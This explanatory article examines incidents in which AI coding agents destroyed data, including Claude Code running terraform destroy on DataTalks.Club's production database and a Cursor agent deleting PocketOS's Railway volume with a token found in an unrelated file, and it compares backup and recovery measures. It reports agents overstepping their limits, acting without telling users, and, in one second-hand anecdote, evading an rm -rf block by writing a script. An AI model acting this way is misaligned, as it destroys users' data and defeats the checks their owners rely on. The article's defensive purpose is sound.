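
Gemini CLI does well here partly because the edit came first, so the software copied the project while the pictures still existed. If the agent had deleted the folder first, the next checkpoint would not have included it. The result also depends on the copy being complete, as Google describes it. Git normally leaves out files the project lists as ignored, and Google doesn't explain on its page whether the shadow repository does the same.

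Restoring the whole project would also discard any code she has written since 10:00, so she should copy her new files somewhere else first.

### Git and backups

Git stores a project's files each time someone makes a commit, and it can restore any one of them without changing the rest. This makes it better than a checkpoint for repairing old damage. Commits also don't expire after a month, and Git can restore a committed file whether an editing tool, a shell command or a person changed it afterwards. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control because it designed checkpoints for quick recovery within a session.

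But if an agent deletes a file that nobody has committed to Git, the file is normally lost, as the ten new pictures were. Git does keep the contents of files that someone has staged, or marked for the next commit, though finding them again takes some skill. Developers also tell Git to ignore certain files, such as those that hold passwords, large data sets or local databases, and these are often hard to replace.

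Frequent commits can help recover files that checkpoints don't cover. One Hacker News reader had told Claude to commit after every terminal command. When Claude deleted the program's main file by mistake, it noticed and undid the deletion on its own. The reader pointed out that Claude had used the wrong command, which worked only because it had just made a commit.

An agent that can use Git can also damage the history. Another reader reported that Claude ran `git reset --hard HEAD~1`, which moves the project back by one commit and discards any uncommitted changes to tracked files. He recovered the dropped commit because Git usually keeps such commits for some weeks, but it would not have kept uncommitted changes. Git stores the history in a hidden `.git` folder inside the project, which an agent can also damage directly, as happened in the September deletion.

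To guard against this, developers push their commits to another computer, often a service such as GitHub. One reader had scheduled a task to do this. The copy is an independent backup only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to rewrite the remote history.

Gemini CLI keeps its shadow repository in the user's home directory, so the repository survives the deletion of the project folder. It wouldn't survive what happened to Matt Shumer, when an agent deleted most of his home directory.

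Operating system backups cover files that Git and the checkpoints miss, whichever program changed them. Apple's Time Machine and Microsoft's File History copy files every hour by default once the user has set them up with a separate disk. File History initially covers only certain folders, such as Documents and the Desktop, so it may miss a project stored elsewhere.

Tassos's second drive saved most of his files because the command targeted only the D: drive. He was partly lucky, since an agent with his permissions could probably have erased the second drive too. A disk that he unplugged after each backup would have been safe from any command.

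## DataTalks.Club, February 2026: backups deleted together with the database

Cloud providers can back up a customer's database every night, so the customer doesn't need a second disk. Alexey Grigorev had backups of this kind when Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, his community for people learning data engineering and machine learning. The backups disappeared from his account along with the database. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, gives a timeline of that night, and he added details in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

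### Terraform and its state file

Grigorev's course platform ran on AWS, and he managed it with Terraform, a HashiCorp tool. A Terraform user writes configuration files that describe the servers, networks and databases they want. `terraform plan` lists the changes needed to match those files, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` removes everything Terraform manages in that project.

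Terraform keeps a state file to match the configuration to real objects. If the configuration describes a database called `courses`, the state file contains that database's ID at AWS. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes had no state file and used tags on the objects instead, but not every kind of object supports tags.

Before each operation, Terraform queries the cloud provider about the objects in its state file. It doesn't search the account for others, so if the file is missing, Terraform plans to create everything in the configuration, even if all of it is already running. By default, Terraform stores the file on the user's own computer. HashiCorp's *State* warns that users can lose it there and recommends shared remote storage.

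The `terraform destroy` command also deletes whatever the state file lists, even if that includes the infrastructure of a live business. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* describes the command as a way to clean up temporary objects and notes that users typically won't want to destroy long-lived production objects.

### From a new laptop to `terraform destroy`

Grigorev wanted to move the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. Claude Code recommended a separate Terraform setup for it, but he refused because sharing the course platform's private network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, so one Terraform project covered both sites.

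At about 10 PM on Thursday 26 February 2026, he started the deployment from a new laptop. He thought the state file was in S3, Amazon's file storage service, but it was on his old computer. Claude Code ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. He told Rootly that he had expected five or six new resources but that the plan contained about a hundred. The agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests, so it started creating them before he had taken in the number. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates of the course platform's resources.

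Grigorev asked the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview, he said he had also told it to leave production alone and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the production state file. He pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the old resources with the new ones. The agent unpacked the archive, and the production state file replaced the new one without his noticing.

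The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them through Terraform would be cleaner. This would have been sensible with the earlier state file, which listed only duplicates. But the production file had replaced it, so the command deleted the course platform's database, network, load balancers and servers. Any remaining duplicates were probably not listed in the production file, in which case the command would not have removed them.

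`terraform destroy` normally lists every object it will delete and waits for the user to type "yes". The prompt, shown in HashiCorp's *Manage AWS RDS instances*, includes the warning "There is no undo." Grigorev mentions an auto-approve command in his timeline, which skips this prompt. He saw that the agent was about to run `terraform destroy` and let it, judging the command by its name and by what he believed was in the state file. If he had read the list, he would have seen the production database on it.

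Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault", because he had delegated `plan`, `apply` and `destroy` to the agent and relied on backups he hadn't fully tested. He is a little generous to the agent. If he did ask for a list before any deletion, the agent should have shown him one before `terraform destroy` too, and it should have told him clearly that it had replaced the state file. But its original advice to use a separate project was good, because an empty state file would have been correct there and Terraform would have created no duplicates to clean up. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude Code has settings that make the agent ask before it acts, and that Anthropic had not commented by the time of publication.

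### Why the backups went too

Grigorev was calm at first because AWS made a backup every night at 2 AM. But the console of RDS, Amazon's hosted database service, showed no snapshots. The service's event log listed that morning's backup, but nothing opened when he clicked on the entry. The log correctly recorded what AWS had done at 2 AM, but he couldn't use it to check whether the copy still existed at 11 PM.

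According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, RDS by default deletes a database's automated backups immediately after the database itself. Terraform has the same default. The table gives the relevant settings from OpenFabr's *Resource*, an older, unofficial copy of the reference for Terraform's AWS plug-in.

| Terraform setting | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `backup_retention_period` | How many days AWS keeps automated backups | 0, meaning no automated backups |
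| `delete_automated_backups` | Whether these backups go when the database goes | Yes |
| `skip_final_snapshot` | Whether AWS deletes the database without taking a last snapshot | No, but the owner must supply a name for the snapshot |
| `deletion_protection` | Whether AWS refuses to delete the database | No |

By default, Terraform takes a final snapshot before it deletes a database, but many people will have changed that setting. If the configuration doesn't name the snapshot, Terraform stops with an error, and the quick way to clear it is to skip the snapshot. HashiCorp's tutorial skips it so that learners can easily remove their practice database. Anyone who copies the tutorial's settings into a real project will have no final snapshot when the database is deleted.

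Grigorev's post doesn't give his settings. He found no final snapshot, and AWS told him that the request was to delete everything, so he had probably skipped the final snapshot and left `delete_automated_backups` at its default. Deletion protection must have been off too. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, AWS turns on deletion protection by default for databases created in its web console, so an owner used to the console may wrongly assume that a database created with Terraform has it too.

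Other engineers have also found the defaults surprising. In GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, an engineer proposed changing the setting in the company's own deployment tool, since users might otherwise discover that their backups were missing just when they needed them. Since 2018, AWS has let customers keep these backups and use them to restore a deleted database to a chosen moment (*Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion*). AWS charges for retained backups, which may be why it doesn't keep them by default, as customers who often delete test databases would not want to pay for backups of each one.

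Manual snapshots survive the deletion of a database because RDS treats each one as a separate resource. An administrator creates a manual snapshot, and it remains until somebody deletes the snapshot itself. A final snapshot works the same way, whereas retained automated backups expire at the end of their retention period. AWS therefore strongly suggests taking a final snapshot even if the owner retains the automated backups.

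If Grigorev had made a manual snapshot in January, it would have survived the deletion of the database, though it would have lacked the latest weeks of homework. But `terraform destroy` also deletes a snapshot if Terraform manages it, and an agent with enough permissions can delete any snapshot with one more command. Such an agent can also delete retained backups, using the command given in AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups*.

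The retention setting may not always work as expected either. In *Issue*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user complained that their backups disappeared although they had configured AWS to keep them. Nobody appears to have confirmed this, but an owner can check by deleting a small test database and looking for its backups.

### Twenty-one hours of data and a day offline

AWS made the nightly copy at 2 AM, and the agent deleted the database at about 11 PM. If only the nightly copy survived, up to 21 hours of students' work was at risk.

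AWS's *DBInstanceAutomatedBackup* says an automated backup contains snapshots and transaction logs, the records of changes needed for point-in-time recovery. If AWS still had those logs, it could have recovered nearly everything. But Grigorev mentions only a snapshot and doesn't say whether the submissions from 26 February were recovered.

He reports that the restored table of course answers had 1,943,200 rows, but not how many it had before. The platform held two and a half years of data, so the table gained an average of about 2,130 rows a day. Twenty-one hours at that rate would be about 1,860 rows, or 0.1% of the table. A gap that small would be hard to see in the total, but a student whose final homework was in it would notice. One course was in its last modules at the time, so the actual number could have been higher.

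The text of the post gives the recovery time as 24 hours, and the timeline suggests about 23. Much of this was waiting. Grigorev's support plan didn't let him open a technical ticket, so around midnight he bought one that added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support replied in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his console. After a call of up to an hour, the support engineer passed the case to an internal team. At about 10 PM on Friday, the snapshot appeared in Grigorev's account and he recreated the database from it.

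Customers can't count on such a copy. According to AWS's reference, automated backups "can't be recovered" once the owner deletes the database. As of June 2026, AWS also advised customers to contact support immediately after an accidental deletion, because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days. Both statements can be true if only AWS's staff can access the remaining copy. But AWS doesn't promise recovery or specify how long a restore would take, and an owner can't test a hidden copy in advance. Grigorev spent the day considering how to rebuild the active course, and expected to lose the older ones for good if AWS couldn't recover the data.

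### Copies outside Terraform

While he waited, Grigorev began setting up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. In the interview, he described a nightly job that exports the latest backup to S3 as ordinary files. This was his most important change, because neither deleting the database nor running `terraform destroy` affects these files, whereas in February the backups were deleted together with the database. He also found that he could load the files into a database on his own computer and experiment with real data, although this puts students' records on one more machine.

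The files are not a fully independent backup, because Grigorev kept everything in the same AWS account. Storing them in a second account, whose credentials the agent never receives, would fix this. Grigorev said he would use separate accounts for development and production if he had a team for each service, but considered it too much work for one person.

He also switched on versioning for the S3 files, so he can restore a deleted file, much as Dropbox's file history saved Baude's notes. Versioning protects well against an ordinary delete command or an export that overwrites a good file with a bad one, but someone with the right permissions can still delete the old versions one by one. Grigorev sees a further barrier in AWS's rule that a storage area, called a bucket, must be empty before it can be deleted. Emptying a bucket of thousands of files is tedious enough to make a person reconsider,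 but an agent can write a loop to do it in a few seconds.

A nightly export doesn't reduce the amount of data at risk, either. If the database were deleted at 11 PM again, Grigorev could restore it without AWS's help, but he might still lose most of a day's data.

### Remote state and deletion protection

Grigorev moved the Terraform state to S3, where any of his computers can read it. If it had already been there, Terraform on the new laptop would have read the production state and proposed a handful of new resources instead of a hundred, and there would have been no duplicates to delete.

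Remote state doesn't make `terraform destroy` safer, though, because the command then works on production from every laptop that can read the state file. In February, the new laptop could not have destroyed the course platform until the archive arrived. HashiCorp also recommends remote storage because it can lock the state during a run, but a lock only stops two people from changing the same system at once. Access to the file also needs care, since Terraform can store database passwords in it as plain text. Grigorev later moved AI Shipping Labs into its own Terraform project, as Claude Code had advised, so destroying one site no longer destroys the other.

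He also enabled deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting makes it reject any plan that would destroy the resource. But the setting is stored in the configuration, not the state file. According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, removing the database's entry from the configuration therefore removes the protection too, and Terraform deletes the database. An agent tidying up the configuration could delete the database this way without running `terraform destroy`.

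AWS's protection is stronger because AWS refuses the request, whichever program sends it. In *Prevent_destroy with apply*, another thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user explains that only a rule in an outside system can reliably prevent destruction. In February, AWS's protection would have stopped the agent from deleting the database, and the error message would probably have alerted Grigorev to the wrong state file.

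But an authorised agent can switch the protection off with a single command, without interrupting the service. It might well do so if it treats the error as an obstacle to finishing the cleanup. Grigorev recalled a Twitter post about an agent, Codex, that was blocked from using `rm -rf` to delete files and wrote a Python script to delete them instead. The anecdote is second-hand, but it illustrates the risk. It is safer to give the agent credentials that don't allow it to delete the database or change its protection.

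Switching off deletion protection leaves a record in AWS's logs. *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled*, published by Elastic, which sells security software, describes a rule that detects this event and raises an alert. The alert may come too late to prevent the deletion, because an agent can send the delete request seconds after the protection is off, but it still allows the owner to call support that night instead of a week later.

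Grigorev's last change was to stop letting Claude Code execute Terraform commands or write files in his Terraform work. He now generates the plan, reads it and runs each command himself. This would have prevented the February deletion if he had read the plan carefully. Of his measures, it also depends most on his patience, and he told Rootly that he is still overconfident in his Terraform skills.

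### Testing the restore every night

Many owners check that a backup exists but never try to restore from it. The file may be incomplete, the password that unlocks it may be missing, or the restore may take far longer than expected. A restore test finds such problems before an emergency by rebuilding the database from the backup.

Grigorev automated a test of his backups. At about 3 AM, an hour after the nightly backup, a small program creates a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program then counts the rows in one table with the query `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM email`. If the query works, AWS stops the new database but keeps it, so he pays for storage but not computing time. The program then deletes the previous night's copy.

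This gives him a recent replica as well as a test. If his database disappeared at 11 PM, he could start the replica and point the website to it without calling AWS. Recovery would take perhaps an hour instead of a day, but he would still lose any data written since 2 AM.

The query shows only that the database starts and that the `email` table exists, so it succeeds even if the table is empty. A better test would compare the count with the previous night's and check the date of the newest homework submission. If the table shrank by half, or the newest submission was three days old, the program should raise an alarm and keep the older replica. Keeping only one replica is still risky, because damage that nobody notices by 3 AM will be in the next copy.

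The test also would not have revealed the problem that Grigorev had in February. At 3 AM on 26 February, the backup existed and would presumably have restored correctly. It disappeared when the database was deleted. To discover that this would happen, he would have had to create a practice database with the same settings, delete it with `terraform destroy`, and then try to restore it. The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 raises a similar question about Railway's backups, and owners can use the same kind of drill to answer it for their own provider.

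### Immutable backups

All of Grigorev's copies are vulnerable because somebody in his AWS account has permission to delete them. With an immutable backup, the storage service refuses every request to delete or overwrite the copy until a set date, and nobody can shorten that period.

The data company Snowflake sells backups of this kind and claims that no user, role or agent, including the account administrator, can alter or delete them. Amazon's Object Lock offers similar protection for files in S3. It would suit Grigorev's nightly exports, since they are already separate files with versioning switched on.

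The cost of locked storage depends on how long each export is locked. If a course platform exports 20 gigabytes every night and locks each export for 30 days, it always stores 30 exports, or 600 gigabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, this costs $12 a month, which is little compared with the cost of losing the database. But if someone types 3,000 days instead of 30, the platform must keep that night's export for more than eight years. An agent that can create locked copies could make the same mistake with much larger files, so its credentials should not allow it to set the lock period.

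Locked copies also keep data that the owner should erase. If a student asks the platform to delete her records, staff can remove them from the live database but not from the 30 exports. Her records will remain there for up to a month, and a long retention period may conflict with erasure duties under European Union law. If staff restore an export from before her request, her records return to the live database. The platform therefore needs a list of erasure requests, stored outside the database, so that staff can repeat the deletions after every restore.

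Some developers encrypt each person's records with a separate key and destroy the key when that person asks for erasure. The locked copy doesn't change, but nobody can read that person's records any more. The keys therefore need as much protection as the backups, because an agent that deleted all the keys would make every locked copy useless.

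## PocketOS, April 2026: one API call, delayed deletion and the limits of the provider's backups

Two months after Grigorev's loss, an agent deleted PocketOS's production database with one request to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted it. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave his account on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Three days later, Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, gave the provider's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

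### A staging task that deleted production data

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in staging, a test version of the system, it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database's files. According to Crane, nobody had asked it to delete anything.

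The agent needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that point to an app. The agent then used `curl`, a command for sending web requests, to send Railway a single instruction, `volumeDelete`, with the ID of the production volume. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume, which Crane says took nine seconds. The volume's backups disappeared as well.

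Neither company has published enough detail to establish why a job in staging reached production. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but an agent's explanation is weak evidence, as the Replit case showed. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in one environment, and the delete operation applies to the volume. If staging and production each had an instance of the same volume, one request could have removed both. Alternatively, the agent may have sent the wrong ID.

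Crane restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, his customers had no record of the people arriving to collect rental cars. He spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway recovered the data that weekend. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) dates Crane's announcement to Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* dates it to Monday 27 April, probably because of the time difference. Crane said that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper gave the same figure, but counted from when he and Crane connected. He had replied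 to Crane on X before Crane published his long post, so he probably knew about the deletion well before the 30 minutes began. PocketOS had been without its current data for about two days by the time it was restored.

The two companies described the same request but disagreed about what had made it so harmful.

| | Crane, 25 April | Railway, late April |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Nothing warned him that a token for managing domains could delete volumes | The token had the broadest scope; narrower ones existed, but the choice wasn't obvious |
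| Deletion | Railway asked for no confirmation | The API deleted at once, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they went with it | They looked unavailable; Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" |
| Recovery | Only a three-month-old copy, and no answer after 30 hours | Railway recovered all the data |

Crane wrote his account during the emergency, before he knew that his data had survived. Railway wrote its post afterwards, and much of it promotes the company's own tools for agents. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

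### What the token could do

Railway's *Public API* lists three kinds of token that customers can create in the dashboard. An account token works on everything the customer can access, a workspace token on one workspace, and a project token on a single environment of one project, such as staging. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", able to do anything anywhere, but he was wrong about where they all work. His own was an account token. Users create one by selecting "No workspace" from a menu, a label that doesn't make clear that this option gives the broadest access. Abdelwahab accepted that the process led people towards more access than they needed.

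A project token for staging would probably have prevented the deletion, because Railway would have rejected a request affecting production. But Crane wanted to manage domains, and if they belonged to the live site, he needed a production token. None of Railway's three kinds of token is limited to particular operations. As far as the documentation shows, a production token used only for domains could still have deleted the production volume, so his complaint was justified on the point that mattered most to him.

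In November 2026, Railway still limited these tokens only by resource. In mariocodesforfun's forum thread about read-only access, another user asked for read-only tokens for agents. These would suit an agent that only inspects logs, but not one that has to add a domain. In August 2026, Railway documented access groups, which limit the projects each team member can see but don't change what a workspace token can access.

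Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server instead (MCP is a common standard for offering tools to agents). The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may use, and the agent receives a short-lived token that isn't stored on disk. An agent can still do damage after this change, although Abdelwahab claims it can't go rogue because the server offers only a fixed set of tools. It can use a permitted tool on the wrong database, or use an old account token left in a file to bypass the server, much as the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's dashboard. Anyone who switches to the MCP server should also find and revoke their old tokens.

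### Why the dashboard waited and the API didn't

Until August 2025, deleting a volume on Railway was final. Railway then introduced a 48-hour grace period in which the owner could restore a deleted volume with one click (*Changelog #0252*, 2025). Abdelwahab published a simplified version of the code in a post written before the PocketOS deletion. When someone deletes a volume, the code calculates when the real deletion should happen, marks the volume and waits. Railway also emails a restoration link.

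The dashboard and customers' own programs use the same API, but they used different operations to delete a volume. After reading Crane's post, sungkhum started the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, where a reply on Railway's behalf explained that deletions in the dashboard had a grace period and `volumeDelete` did not. Abdelwahab called `volumeDelete` a "legacy endpoint". Yet ten days before the PocketOS deletion, Railway's public documentation still gave it as the way to delete a volume, with a warning that it would permanently delete all the data.

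Abdelwahab attributes the difference to how programs use an API. They are written to assume that once they log in and request a change, the API will make it, and deployment scripts rely on that. For example, a script that removes a test database may need the storage to be free before its next step. This explains why a company would hesitate to change the operation, but not why the most dangerous way to delete a volume had the least protection.

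Railway already knew that people could lose data this way. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer's database failed to start because two volumes were attached at the same place. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban describes using `volumeDelete` to remove one of them, but choosing the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour delay applied only to the dashboard. The thread doesn't mention an agent, but any program that called `volumeDelete` with the wrong ID could have caused the same loss.

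After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed `volumeDelete` to wait 48 hours too, and announced this in its *Changelog #0288* (2026) on 1 May. Railway also delayed the deletion of the volume's backups. PocketOS could not have added this delay itself, because only Railway could change its API.

After an outage in April 2022, the software company Atlassian promised soft deletes across all its systems, with tested plans for reversing them. By the time of the PocketOS deletion, Railway's dashboard had used soft delete for eight months, but Railway had not extended it to the operation that scripts and agents were likely to use.

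### Confirmations that an agent cannot complete

Crane wanted more than a delay. His first demand was that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent can't complete on its own, and he suggested typing the volume's name or approving the request by text message or email. But an agent can type a name, and it could also send back a code if the API required one. A text message to somebody's phone would be a barrier, and so would an email if the agent couldn't read the mailbox.

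The objection is that APIs exist so that programs can work without a person present. Suppose a company's testing system creates a temporary database for each proposed code change and deletes it after the tests. With 60 changes a day, someone would have to approve 60 deletions, and would soon approve them without reading them. Deletions requested at night would wait until morning, and the company would pay for the storage in the meantime.

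This is a good argument against confirming every deletion, but live databases can be treated differently from temporary ones. A provider can let owners mark some volumes as protected and ask for approval only when a program tries to delete those. AWS's deletion protection already separates databases in this way, but an agent with enough permissions can turn it off. Crane's demand would make most sense if applied to that step, so that a person has to approve any request to remove the protection.

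Railway's delay lets scripts keep working while giving the owner two days to object to a deletion, but it doesn't keep the app running. A database can't run without its volume, so PocketOS's customers would still have lost access to their bookings on Friday afternoon, until somebody noticed and restored the volume. An approval step would have prevented both the outage and the data loss. The owner of a live business would want an approval step for deleting the few volumes that matter and a delay for all deletions.

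Railway's own agent stages destructive changes so that the user can review them before they take effect, which is close to what Crane demanded. Abdelwahab doesn't describe a similar review for requests sent directly to the API. Cooper promoted a product called Guardrails after the deletion, but its two policies at the time restricted public web addresses and public network connections, so neither would have affected a request to delete a volume.

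### When people can't find the undo

Railway's 48-hour delay only helps an owner who knows how to use it, and it can end before anyone is back at work. If an agent deletes a volume at 16:00 on a Friday, the delay ends at 16:00 on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

In July 2026 a team accidentally deleted a volume while tidying up and lost the data, even though they noticed the mistake within the grace period. According to the thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, they ran `railway volume attach`, which normally connects a volume to a service, and the tool reported success. The volume list showed the volume as attached and "Ready", alongside the date Railway would delete it, but they couldn't open any files and the dashboard didn't show the volume at all. When they tried to detach it, the tool reported success but the list still showed it as attached.

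Railway's support bot explained that a volume is frozen during the grace period, so these commands don't work normally. The team should have used the restoration link that Railway emailed to the workspace's administrators. The volume held only development data.

The team sensibly checked the result after each command, so they knew that something was wrong, but no message told them where to restore the volume. If `railway volume attach` had refused and mentioned the email, they would probably have recovered everything. An agent trying to reverse its own deletion could easily make the same mistake, and it might tell its user that the volume was back. It may also have no access to the administrators' email, in which case a person would have to undo the deletion.

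The grace period can also confuse someone who does want to delete a volume. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, a thread from August 2026, a user had tried to delete a volume in several ways and believed that every attempt had failed, because the volume was still listed. One attempt had worked, and Railway was keeping the volume for the usual 48 hours. The support bot said that the period can't be shortened, which is a useful protection because an agent can't shorten it either. But a user or agent that keeps trying new deletion commands may eventually delete something else, and this user had a live production volume in the same project.

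### Backups that only looked deleted

Crane criticised Railway most harshly for its backups, which he said were just snapshots stored with the original. Railway's *Backups* still included the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" in November 2026, which supports his claim. These snapshots share unchanged data with the volume, so they offer little protection if the volume is deleted, just as Grigorev's automated backups offered little protection when his database was deleted.

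Yet Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab wrote that the API had performed a cascading delete, which made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. In a cascading delete, removing one record also removes every record that belongs to it. Suppose a provider's own database has one record for a volume and ten for its backups. Deleting the volume's record also deletes the ten backup records. The dashboard builds its list from those records, so it shows no backups, although the stored data may remain on disk until a cleanup program erases it. This is the most likely reading of Abdelwahab's brief description, and it would mean that Crane could not tell from the dashboard whether the backups themselves had been erased.

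Railway hasn't said clearly which copy it used. It may have found the backups that no longer appeared in the dashboard, or it may have used its disaster backups. Abdelwahab says Railway stores these offsite in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Cooper mentioned both kinds to ABC News without saying which Railway used. Neither company published a count of the restored records, so the claim that all the data came back depends on their statements. Crane had been very critical the day before and was now satisfied, so the recovery was probably close to complete.

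Other customers got a different answer around the same time. In *Production PostgreSQL data loss, need recovery assistance*, nouvic reported losing a database with more than 200 users on about 27 April and asked whether Railway kept any snapshots of its own. The reply was that it didn't, and that data could be recovered only from backups the customer had set up. In *Accidental prisma migrate reset on production DB*, also from late April, Railway's bot told another customer that Railway kept no hidden snapshots or block-level copies.

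Railway may keep disaster backups for its own emergencies and not offer them to individual customers, or its support staff may not have known about them. These customers' volumes also still existed, unlike PocketOS's, and a copy made after the damage would have been useless. Whatever the reason, they could not count on the disaster backups. The employee's reply to the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April is harder to explain, because it offered no recovery even though the loss was of the same kind as PocketOS's. Crane's post had 6.8 million views by 30 April, according to Leib, and most customers can't attract that much attention.

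### A deletion inside an intact volume

About a week after Railway's blog post, another customer lost data in a way that the new delay couldn't help with. docrocket-mad, who ran a children's science education business in Atlantic Canada, described the loss in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The business used Postgres, a widely used database program. A Postgres schema is a named group of tables, and `DROP SCHEMA ... CASCADE` removes the group with everything in it. The command destroyed the bookings, customer records and financial records. It's unclear from the thread whether a person or an agent ran it.

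The customer had read the blog post and asked Railway to check its disaster backups. According to the reply pinned as the thread's solution, Railway could intervene in the PocketOS case because the agent had asked Railway to delete a volume. In this customer's case, the volume was intact and Postgres, running normally, had carried out a valid command. Railway could not reverse an individual query unless the customer had made backups.

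Railway can delay the deletion of a volume because its own software receives the request. Database commands go to Postgres instead, which changes its files on the volume, and to Railway these changes look like any other writes to disk. The customer accepted the explanation but thought the blog post had implied that Railway protected against more than it did. The criticism was fair, since Abdelwahab had written that Railway's philosophy was to make every action undoable.

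The customer suggested adding an event trigger to Railway's Postgres template. An event trigger is a small program inside the database that runs when someone issues a command such as `DROP` and can block it. This would prevent many accidents, but not the `TRUNCATE` that emptied Lemos's tables, because Postgres event triggers don't cover that command. An agent with full rights over the database could also remove the trigger first.

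### Point-in-time recovery and why it has to be on already

Point-in-time recovery, or PITR, is designed for this kind of loss. Postgres records each change in a write-ahead log before it changes the main data files. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes a system that continuously copies this log to separate storage. Each week the system also makes a full copy of the database, and each day it makes a smaller copy of what has changed. Railway keeps the last four full copies, so the owner can choose a recovery point from about the last four weeks.

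Suppose the smaller copy finishes at 02:00 and somebody drops the schema at 08:45. The owner selects 08:44 in the dashboard. Railway creates a new Postgres service and loads the database as it was at 02:00, using the weekly copy and the later changes. It then replays the log from 02:00 to 08:44, just before the `DROP` command. The damaged database keeps running next to the new one. If customers have added bookings to other tables since 08:45, the owner can copy only the lost tables back and keep those bookings.

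PITR works only if the owner has enabled it beforehand. Postgres reuses or removes old log files when it no longer needs them, and the replay needs a full copy to start from. Railway therefore offers restore times only from the first full copy after the owner turns the feature on. In the May case, the customer couldn't have enabled it, because Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery for PostgreSQL* still listed the feature as "Planned" on 6 May. The customer could have scheduled daily backups, which would have limited the loss to a day at most. Without them, they had saved the database's files before any restart and were trying to reconstruct the data from whatever log remained.

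PITR can fail without the owner noticing. If the separate storage is unavailable for long enough, Railway's system discards waiting log files to keep the database running, and the owner can no longer restore to that period. In June 2026, dti13 reported in *PITR restore drill fails* that a practice restore of a production database couldn't reach the stored copies.

An agent may be able to damage the PITR copies too. The restored database's settings contain the key to the original database's archive, and Railway warns that this key allows writing as well as reading. Railway's command-line tool can also disable PITR. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends also keeping a dump, an ordinary file containing the database's contents. The table is based on that guide and on Railway's description of its grace periods.

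| Copy or delay | Volume deleted | Schema dropped, volume intact | Whole project deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour delay | Can be undone for 48 hours | No help | Can be undone for 48 hours |
| Volume backups | Don't count on them | Back to the last snapshot | Lost |
| PITR | Don't count on it | Back to a chosen moment | Lost |
| Dump stored outside Railway | Back to the last dump | Back to the last dump | Back to the last dump |

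The guide includes a script that makes a dump every night. However, its example stores the dumps in the same Railway project, although they are meant to survive the loss of that project. An agent with an account token like Crane's might well be able to delete the dumps along with the rest of the project. Railway also mentions storage with another provider, which is the better choice as long as the agent can't read the password for it.

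### Customers who are billed but have no account

PocketOS had a working database again after Crane restored the old copy, but it no longer matched the company's other systems. The deletion hadn't affected the records kept by Stripe, the payment company PocketOS used to bill its customers. Stripe therefore kept charging customers who had joined in the past three months, even though their accounts were missing from the restored database. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks.

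An old copy can be wrong in several ways. Suppose that on 24 April a company restores a copy of its database from 24 January. Anna joined in March, so Stripe charges her but she can't log in. Ben cancelled on 2 April, so Stripe no longer charges him, but the restored database still lists him as a customer and he can log in. Carla moved to a more expensive plan in February, so Stripe charges her for the new plan, but the database lists her on the old one, without the features she pays for.

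To find these cases, staff can export the customer list from Stripe and compare it with the restored database, using the customer number that both systems store. They can then recreate Anna's account, close Ben's and correct Carla's plan. While they do this, they should stop any program that acts on differences between the two systems. Otherwise it might treat Anna's subscription as an error and cancel it, or demand a payment Ben doesn't owe.

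Stripe's records can show that someone paid $240 on 10 April, but perhaps not which car they booked or when they planned to collect it. That may be why Crane also needed calendars and confirmation emails. A company that sends each booking to an outside system has a partial backup there, even if it never meant to create one.

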